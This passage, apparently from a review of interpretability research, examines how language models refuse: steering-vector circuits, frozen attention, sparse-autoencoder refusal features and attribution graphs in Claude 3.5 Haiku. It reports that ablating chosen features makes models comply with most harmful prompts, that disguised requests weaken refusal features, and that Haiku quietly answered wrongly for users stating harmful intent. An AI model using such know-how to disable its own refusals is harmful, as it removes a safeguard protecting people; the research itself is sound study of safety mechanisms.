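The same figures make the controls less convincing. The vector can affect the output only through those direct connections, and in Gemma the circuit's complement keeps about 8 of the 100, so the complement would probably score low even if many of the earlier connections were redundant. A random circuit of 1,800 connections contains about a fifth of the total, so it would include all of a given three-connection chain from the vector to the output less than 1% of the time. Random circuits that keep the same output connections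 would be a stricter control.

The team also used the same two sets of prompts to find the circuits and to score them, and they calculated the scores from logits on fixed text. They don't report testing the replies that the circuit generates on its own. That test would be worth running, because Tan's metric changed on varied requests without any drop in refusals.

### Why frozen attention patterns barely matter

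Cheng and colleagues tested whether the vector affects which tokens the heads attend to (through their queries and keys) or what they copy from those tokens (through their values). At each step of a reply, they ran the model without the vector and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran it with the vector on the same text, forced the heads to use the saved weights, and took the next token from this second run. The vector could therefore change the information the heads copied, but not which tokens they attended to.

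They blocked three other routes for comparison. The table shows by how many percentage points each intervention reduced the steering effect, with the models in the order Gemma, Llama, Qwen.

| What the team blocked | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention patterns | 3, 11, 5 | 6, 15, 13 | 8.83 |
| All changes in values | 57, 96, 47 | 74, 60, 50 | 64.00 |
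| The vector's direct effect on values | 35, 86, 17 | 60, 38, 46 | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 29, 50, 60 | 23, 76, 33 | 45.17 |

The paper's headline figure of 8.83% is therefore an average of six percentage-point differences. It mixes two measures, because the team counted refusals of harmless prompts by searching for stock phrases and used a judge model for harmful ones. Still, freezing the patterns reduced performance far less on average than any other intervention.

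The low cost follows largely from where the vector is. It has the same value s at every position, and a head's attention weights sum to 1. Leaving out rescaling:

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · (x_j + s) = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j + W_O · W_V · s

The last term contains no attention weights because the vector is present at every position. The head therefore writes the same contribution from the vector whichever positions it attends to. With rescaling included, the attention pattern can change the length of this term but not its direction.

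If the signal were present only at the word "bomb", the last term would become A_i,bomb · W_O · W_V · s. A head that gave the word 60% of its attention would pass on thirty times as much as a head that gave it 2%. Natural refusal is closer to this case, because the evidence of harm begins at particular words and heads have to move it to other positions. The frozen-attention test shows that a vector added at every position can work without heads that attend to particular words. It therefore doesn't contradict accounts of natural refusal based on where heads attend, such as the detection heads of Chu and colleagues or the eight heads that Tan found. The equivalent test for natural refusal would run a harmful prompt with attention patterns from a matched harmless one.

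The result also depends on where in the model researchers add a vector. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added to the heads' queries. These vectors can affect the model only by changing which tokens the heads attend to. When they removed the parts of such a vector that shifted attention the most, its effect on truthfulness largely disappeared.

The term W_O · W_V · s is a fixed vector for each head, so researchers can examine it without a prompt. Cheng and colleagues checked which tokens' logits it would raise. For head 16.1 in Gemma, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The head gave similar words for every refusal vector they tried, including one that did not itself point towards any recognisable words. Other heads are less clear. The team illustrates head 17.7 with "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the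 head's top twenty tokens also include "ciudad" and "jButton".

### Different vectors, similar circuits

In Gemma and Llama, the team also trained two vectors. One made the desired replies more probable, and the other made the model prefer the desired reply to its opposite. The three vectors in each model pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet for any two of their circuits, roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. Each vector's circuit also carried most of the effect of the other two vectors.

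One possible reason is that the vectors differ mainly in parts that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that directions learned to detect a concept include such parts, and that removing them made the directions much better at steering. The refusal vectors seem to contain them too. Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of the numbers in Gemma's vectors and about 96% of those in Llama's to zero, and the vectors kept most of their effect. The remaining numbers overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance.

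With only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left, Llama's main vector still suppressed most refusals of harmful prompts, but it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless ones. Suppressing refusal and producing it may therefore depend on partly different routes through the model, and a single circuit averaged over both would hide the difference.

The three vectors are not fully independent either. The team trained two of them partly on replies generated with the first. It also added all three at the same layer, so their effects pass through the same later layers. As in Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks, some of the overlap may be unrelated to the behaviour, and the shared connections may serve any vector that changes how a reply is worded. Testing a vector for an unrelated concept at the same layer would show how much of the circuit is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues tested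 only refusal and acknowledge that some of their findings may be unique to it.

### What carries over to natural refusal

The circuit describes how later layers use a refusal signal once it exists, which fills part of a gap left by the studies of the refusal direction. It can't explain how a model decides to refuse, because it begins after the vector is added. The search excludes the earlier layers, which are identical in both runs, but much of the recognition of harm may happen there.

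Even this part may not carry over completely, because a natural signal varies in strength across positions, while the added vector is equally strong everywhere. The model might use some routes only when the signal appears where it normally doesn't.

The harmful prompts give the closest link to natural refusal because the model refuses them without steering. Subtracting the vector shows which connections carry the change when part of the signal is removed. But the vector is subtracted uniformly, just as it is added. A more direct test would leave the vector out, replace the circuit's values on a harmful prompt with its values on a harmless one, and check whether the model still refuses. If it did, natural refusal would have other routes to the output.

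There are also general reasons to be cautious about inferring a model's own mechanism from steering. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts in the same Gemma model and split them into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few recognisable properties. The feature for the intended concept was among the top twenty in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoders may partly explain this, but the result is consistent with a vector changing behaviour without resembling what the model normally uses. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that steering a model's judgments could favour particular answer positions over the intended meaning.

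### Can a reader use 16,100 connections?

Inspecting every connection in the Qwen circuit would take a person 268 hours at one minute per connection. *Query Circuits* notes that people already struggle to inspect circuits with hundreds or thousands of connections, which researchers in this field consider small. Cheng and colleagues' diagrams show 100 connections each, or 11% of Gemma's circuit and 0.6% of Qwen's.

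Besides being large, the refusal circuit is less well explained than the name circuit in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues made the name circuit readable by sorting its heads into seven groups and identifying the step each group performs. The refusal circuit has word lists for some heads but no such sequence of steps. Its MLPs are among its most important parts, since about half of the strongest connections in all three models lead into them, but the team did not examine them closely.

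The totals are easier to use than the list. They led the team to ask whether attention patterns matter, which it tested by freezing all the patterns at once. About 44% of the connections in the Llama and Qwen circuits (roughly 5,900 and 7,000, respectively) feed queries or keys. Freezing the patterns blocks all of these connections, yet it caused a drop of at most 15 percentage points, which suggests that the circuits contain many unnecessary connections.

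A different search might find a much smaller circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the integrated-gradients method with a slower search on another task. In the four larger models, circuits from the slower search kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while integrated-gradients circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. The 16,100 connections reproduce most of the steering effect in Qwen, but that number is weak evidence of the minimum needed.

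The list of connections may also depend on the search settings. In a Llama chat model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how the same method replaced values and combined scores across examples. On a number-comparison task, the overlap with the original circuit fell to 0.086. Cheng and colleagues found circuits with similar faithfulness when they tried different scores and sets of responses, but those circuits could still contain different connections.

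## Explaining refusal with features instead of heads

The circuits for steering refusal consist of connections between whole heads and whole MLPs, which may be part of why they are so large. Researchers can also describe a model in terms of features, which are directions in its activations that each represent one recognisable property, such as "this request is harmful". If dozens of heads write the same few features, a description using features would be shorter than a list of heads.

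### Why a head may be the wrong unit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looks for units smaller than heads and MLPs because one head can have many unrelated functions. Ablating a head removes all of them at once, so refusals may drop because the model lost a function that has nothing to do with harm. Ablating neurons inside an MLP has the same problem, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons.

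Many heads can also perform the same function. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, repeats the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". The heads involved find "Sally" partly through features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. To change the answer, the team had to alter these features' influence in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect self-repair. A search that ablates one head at a time could easily miss all of these heads.

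### How features replace heads and MLPs

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of them from a model's activations and rewrites the residual stream as a sum:

stream = Σ_i (a_i · d_i) + b + ε

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε is what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training rewards a small ε and few active features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Finding the refusal direction requires prompts sorted into harmful and harmless, but learning a dictionary doesn't. But a dictionary has thousands of features, and researchers have to find out which ones matter.

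An autoencoder describes the stream at one layer and doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and adds to the outputs of the MLPs from that layer onwards. With these features, they build an attribution graph for one prompt and one next token:

1. Run the model and record the active features. The graph leaves out inactive features, even if another feature has suppressed them.
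2. Freeze every head's attention weights. The graph can then show what a head copies, but not why it attends where it does.
3. Add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The total now matches the real model on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
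5. Prune the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
6. Group features with similar meanings by hand.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the small diagrams in published papers depend heavily on researchers grouping nodes by hand.

### Twenty features per prompt in Gemma and Llama

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution patching scores a single next token, and when used alone in Gemma, it often picked features for things like creativity and programming syntax.

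They therefore started from the refusal direction, which affects whole replies. In each layer, they selected the ten features whose directions were closest to it. They used attribution patching only to rank these candidates, averaging each feature's estimated effect over the prompt, and kept the top 20. For comparison, they ran the same prompt with the refusal direction removed, so they didn't need a second prompt of the same length. Finally, they tested the 20 features on complete replies.

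Suppressing the features weakened refusal in both models, and strengthening them made the models refuse harmless requests. The intervention also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics by 2.1 percentage points and Llama's accuracy on science questions by 4.1. Yeo and colleagues picked the features separately for each prompt and tested them on that same prompt. This shows that twenty features can control refusal of a given request, but not that the same twenty work for every request. Because the search started from the refusal direction, it would also miss features that affect refusal without pointing in that direction.

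The team next tested whether features for harm activate features for refusal. They picked 20 features for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The team called these refusal features and the rest harm features. Suppressing the refusal features weakened refusal much more than suppressing a category's own harm features did.

They then suppressed only the harm features and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt, where the refusal features are most active. As a control, they suppressed random sets containing 100 times as many features.

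| Model | Features suppressed | Drop in refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

Zhao and colleagues showed that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and this experiment adds a causal link from harmfulness to refusal. But about half of the refusal features' activity remained after the harm features were suppressed. Other harm features, outside the list of 20 per category, could account for what remained. The experiment also pushed the harm features below zero instead of just switching them off, so the table may overstate what they normally contribute.

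The refusal features also tracked the models' decisions on a separate set of disguised harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues compared each disguised request with a plainly worded version that the model refused. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When the model refused anyway, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. In Llama, the harm features were 10% weaker even when the disguise worked, so most of the loss seems to come after the model detects the harmful content.

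### Inactive features that affect refusal

Yeo and four of his co-authors also worked on *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). That study used the same two models and looked, for each prompt, for a set of features whose removal makes the model comply. With those features removed, Llama gave harmful replies to about 70% of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma to 33%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful replies from Llama and five from Gemma.

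Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Most had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. Using features instead of heads therefore doesn't guarantee a short list.

Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on these prompts. When the team removed only the active features, the number of prompts with harmful replies fell from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should change nothing because its activation is already zero. The team concludes that removing the active features causes some of the inactive ones to become active and produce the same effect. Including those features in the removed set keeps them at zero. The backup name movers in GPT-2 work in a similar way, but they are heads rather than features.

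The evidence that these features are backups for refusal is weaker in Llama. After the active features were removed, 74% of the inactive ones came on at chat-format tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and a transformer position can't receive information from later positions, so activity there can't depend on whether the request is harmful. The features might still add a constant push towards refusal, which later heads could pick up, but their activity could also be a side effect of damaging the model. Yeo and colleagues left this token out of their own study because its unusually large activations weren't very informative.

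In Gemma, the reactivated features appeared at a wider range of tokens. When the team strengthened them at the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced broken sentences containing the word "no".

The team also searched for features that matter in combination. They trained a model to predict whether a prompt is harmful from single features and from products of pairs:

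prediction = w₀ + Σ_i (w_i · x_i) + Σ_{i<j} (v_i · v_j) · x_i · x_j

Here x_i is the activation of feature i, and the product v_i · v_j measures how much features i and j matter together. Removing only the features this search added led to harmful replies on 330 of 372 prompts in Llama, but on only 8 in Gemma. In Llama, however, removing the added features also switched off some of the original ones and reduced the activity of the others by 81% on average, so the two sets are not independent.

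### From bleach and ammonia to a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, built with a transcoder of 30 million features, to trace a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the request to the first word of the reply. They asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Unlike Tan's pairs of requests, which each had one harmful word, this request has no word that is harmful by itself, so the model has to combine two words with what it learned about chemistry.

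Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the team traced that token back through the graph. Leaving out the side branches, they found this chain:

"bleach" and "ammonia" → dangers of mixing them → harmful request → refusal → say "I"

Features that detect a conversation between a human and an assistant also contribute. Another group of features promotes a warning to the user, but the assistant and refusal features normally suppress it. The team then suppressed one group at a time in the real model.

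| Features suppressed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the two | Wrote the advertisement, with a warning only later |
| Harmful request | Wrote a safety announcement instead of an advertisement |
| Human and assistant | Gave an immediate warning instead of its usual refusal |

A refusal rate would not distinguish between these three results, because the model stopped refusing in all of them. The replies show that the model can stop linking danger to refusal and still use information about the danger. This comes closer than most studies of refusal to the explanation of the name circuit, which identifies a function for each group of heads. However, the evidence comes from one prompt, and the interventions pushed features well outside their usual range.

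To see whether the same structure exists more generally, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the transcoder weights between features, which don't depend on a prompt. A general "harmful request" feature receives input from features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination and blackmail, and feeds into refusal features in later layers. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, while the general one is active mostly when a user asks for something harmful.

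They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were repeatedly influential when the model refused, and were strongly connected to one another. The features fell loosely into several groups, which the team considers consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about kinds of harm in its main training, and that later training connects these to a new, general concept of a harmful request. As evidence, they report that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries trained on base models, which haven't learned to refuse. Some of their "refusal features" have labels about caution, safety or approval. These may be older concepts that the chat model uses when it refuses, and a dictionary trained on chats might describe the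 same step differently.

The graphs showed a different mechanism for questions that Haiku can't answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default. When the model recognises a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and it answers. Declining is therefore the default here, unlike in the bleach example. This account is also incomplete. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the other interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

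### How harmful intent changes attention

The bleach graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show whether harm changes where heads attend. A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) looked at this. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, with the model giving wrong answers rather than openly refusing.

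They first checked whether the model still represented which answer was right. It did in about 93% of cases, where a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. However, the heads that normally carry the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably. This rules out the explanation that these heads select the right answer and a later layer reverses the selection.

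The researchers then used the method of Kamath and colleagues to explain the change in attention. A head's score for a position depends on features at two places, the position that is looking and the one it looks at:

attention score = Σ_i Σ_j (a_i · c_j · w_ij) + constants and errors

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the looking position, c_j is the activation of feature j at the other position, and w_ij is the head's weight for the pair. A positive weight increases attention to the other position, and a negative weight reduces it.

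Normally, a feature for "needs a multiple-choice answer" combines with the "correct answer" feature to make the heads attend to the right option. When the user states a harmful intent, a refusal feature also becomes active. In ordinary conversations, this feature appears when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. Here, it combines with features for harmful content to lower the attention score. The weight of this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

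For this to change the answer, the harm features have to lower the right option's score more than the wrong one's. Suppose the scores are 4 and 2, so the right option gets about seven times as much attention. Lowering both by 2 leaves that ratio the same, but lowering the right option by 3 and the wrong one by 1 makes the head attend to them equally. An accuracy of 48.1% is close to guessing, which fits a mechanism that evens out the scores better than one that consistently selects the wrong answer.

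Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers changed only its effect on where some middle-layer heads attend. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. One explanation they offer is that the model assesses harm across many layers and features, so suppressing one feature isn't enough.

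The study shows that heads can still be essential to an explanation based on features. The same heads carry the right answer in both cases, but a different mix of features directs their attention. A researcher who ablated these heads would probably find that they matter for multiple-choice questions in general, and could easily miss their connection to refusal. It is less clear whether ordinary refusals use the same mechanism. The researchers saw a similar interaction when a user asked for a medical diagnosis or for help with a fake invoice, but they present all these findings as early work.

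### Reconstruction errors and missing attention

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer test model. The largest one's features alone predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of varied prompts, excluding those where the model was very confident. Error nodes fill this gap in a graph, but sometimes they are almost all it shows. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The team could see active refusal features at the end of the prompt but could not trace where they came from.

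Even a dictionary that reproduces the activations well may compute them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it. This matters for refusal because the chain from a word in the prompt to "I" spans much of the model. The bleach experiment partly addresses this concern because it tested the model's actual replies.

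Freezing attention can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a refusal. In one test, Haiku began to answer a disguised request, then stopped and refused. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features that seemed to help start the refusal. The model still refused when attention was frozen, but it kept complying when attention could change. The group's main effect therefore ran through attention, which the graph had left out.

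Kamath and colleagues' method fills part of this gap, but it explains a head's score for only one position at a time. The share of attention a position gets also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and researchers still have to find those effects by hand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) also explains why heads attend where they do. Its method needs only one run of the model and does not require replacing the MLPs.

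### Dictionaries and single prompts

Researchers can agree on what head 9.6 is because heads are part of the model's design, but features depend on the dictionary used. In their refusal study, Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values share only about 30% of their features. A refusal feature in one dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

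The number of features in a circuit also depends on the size of the dictionary, because a larger dictionary often splits a general feature into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Differences between the dictionaries may therefore partly explain why Gemma has seven refusal features and Haiku has several dozen. For the same reason, a circuit of 20 features isn't necessarily simpler than one of 26 heads.

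Feature labels are another source of error. Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's features by the kinds of harmful request on which they were active, then asked people to sort a sample of them using their descriptions and example texts. The two sortings agreed only about 13% of the time. This weakens any explanation that relies on what the features supposedly mean, but it doesn't undermine the ablation results.

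An attribution graph covers one token of one reply, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples in their paper as successes. Their broader 200-prompt test suggests that the refusal features are a regular part of how Haiku refuses, but it doesn't show that every refusal follows the chain they found for bleach and ammonia.

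### Training models to have small circuits

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut each model down to the part needed for a simple task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were small enough for a person to follow. Their units were the model's own neurons and the individual numbers in its residual stream, so the explanation didn't depend on a separate dictionary.

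Forcing more weights to zero made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the chat models in most refusal studies have billions. The researchers also didn't study refusal. Finding a small refusal circuit in a sparse model trained to refuse would show that such a circuit is possible, but not that existing chat models have one. The researchers had some early success using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would be a more direct way to study refusal in the models people use.
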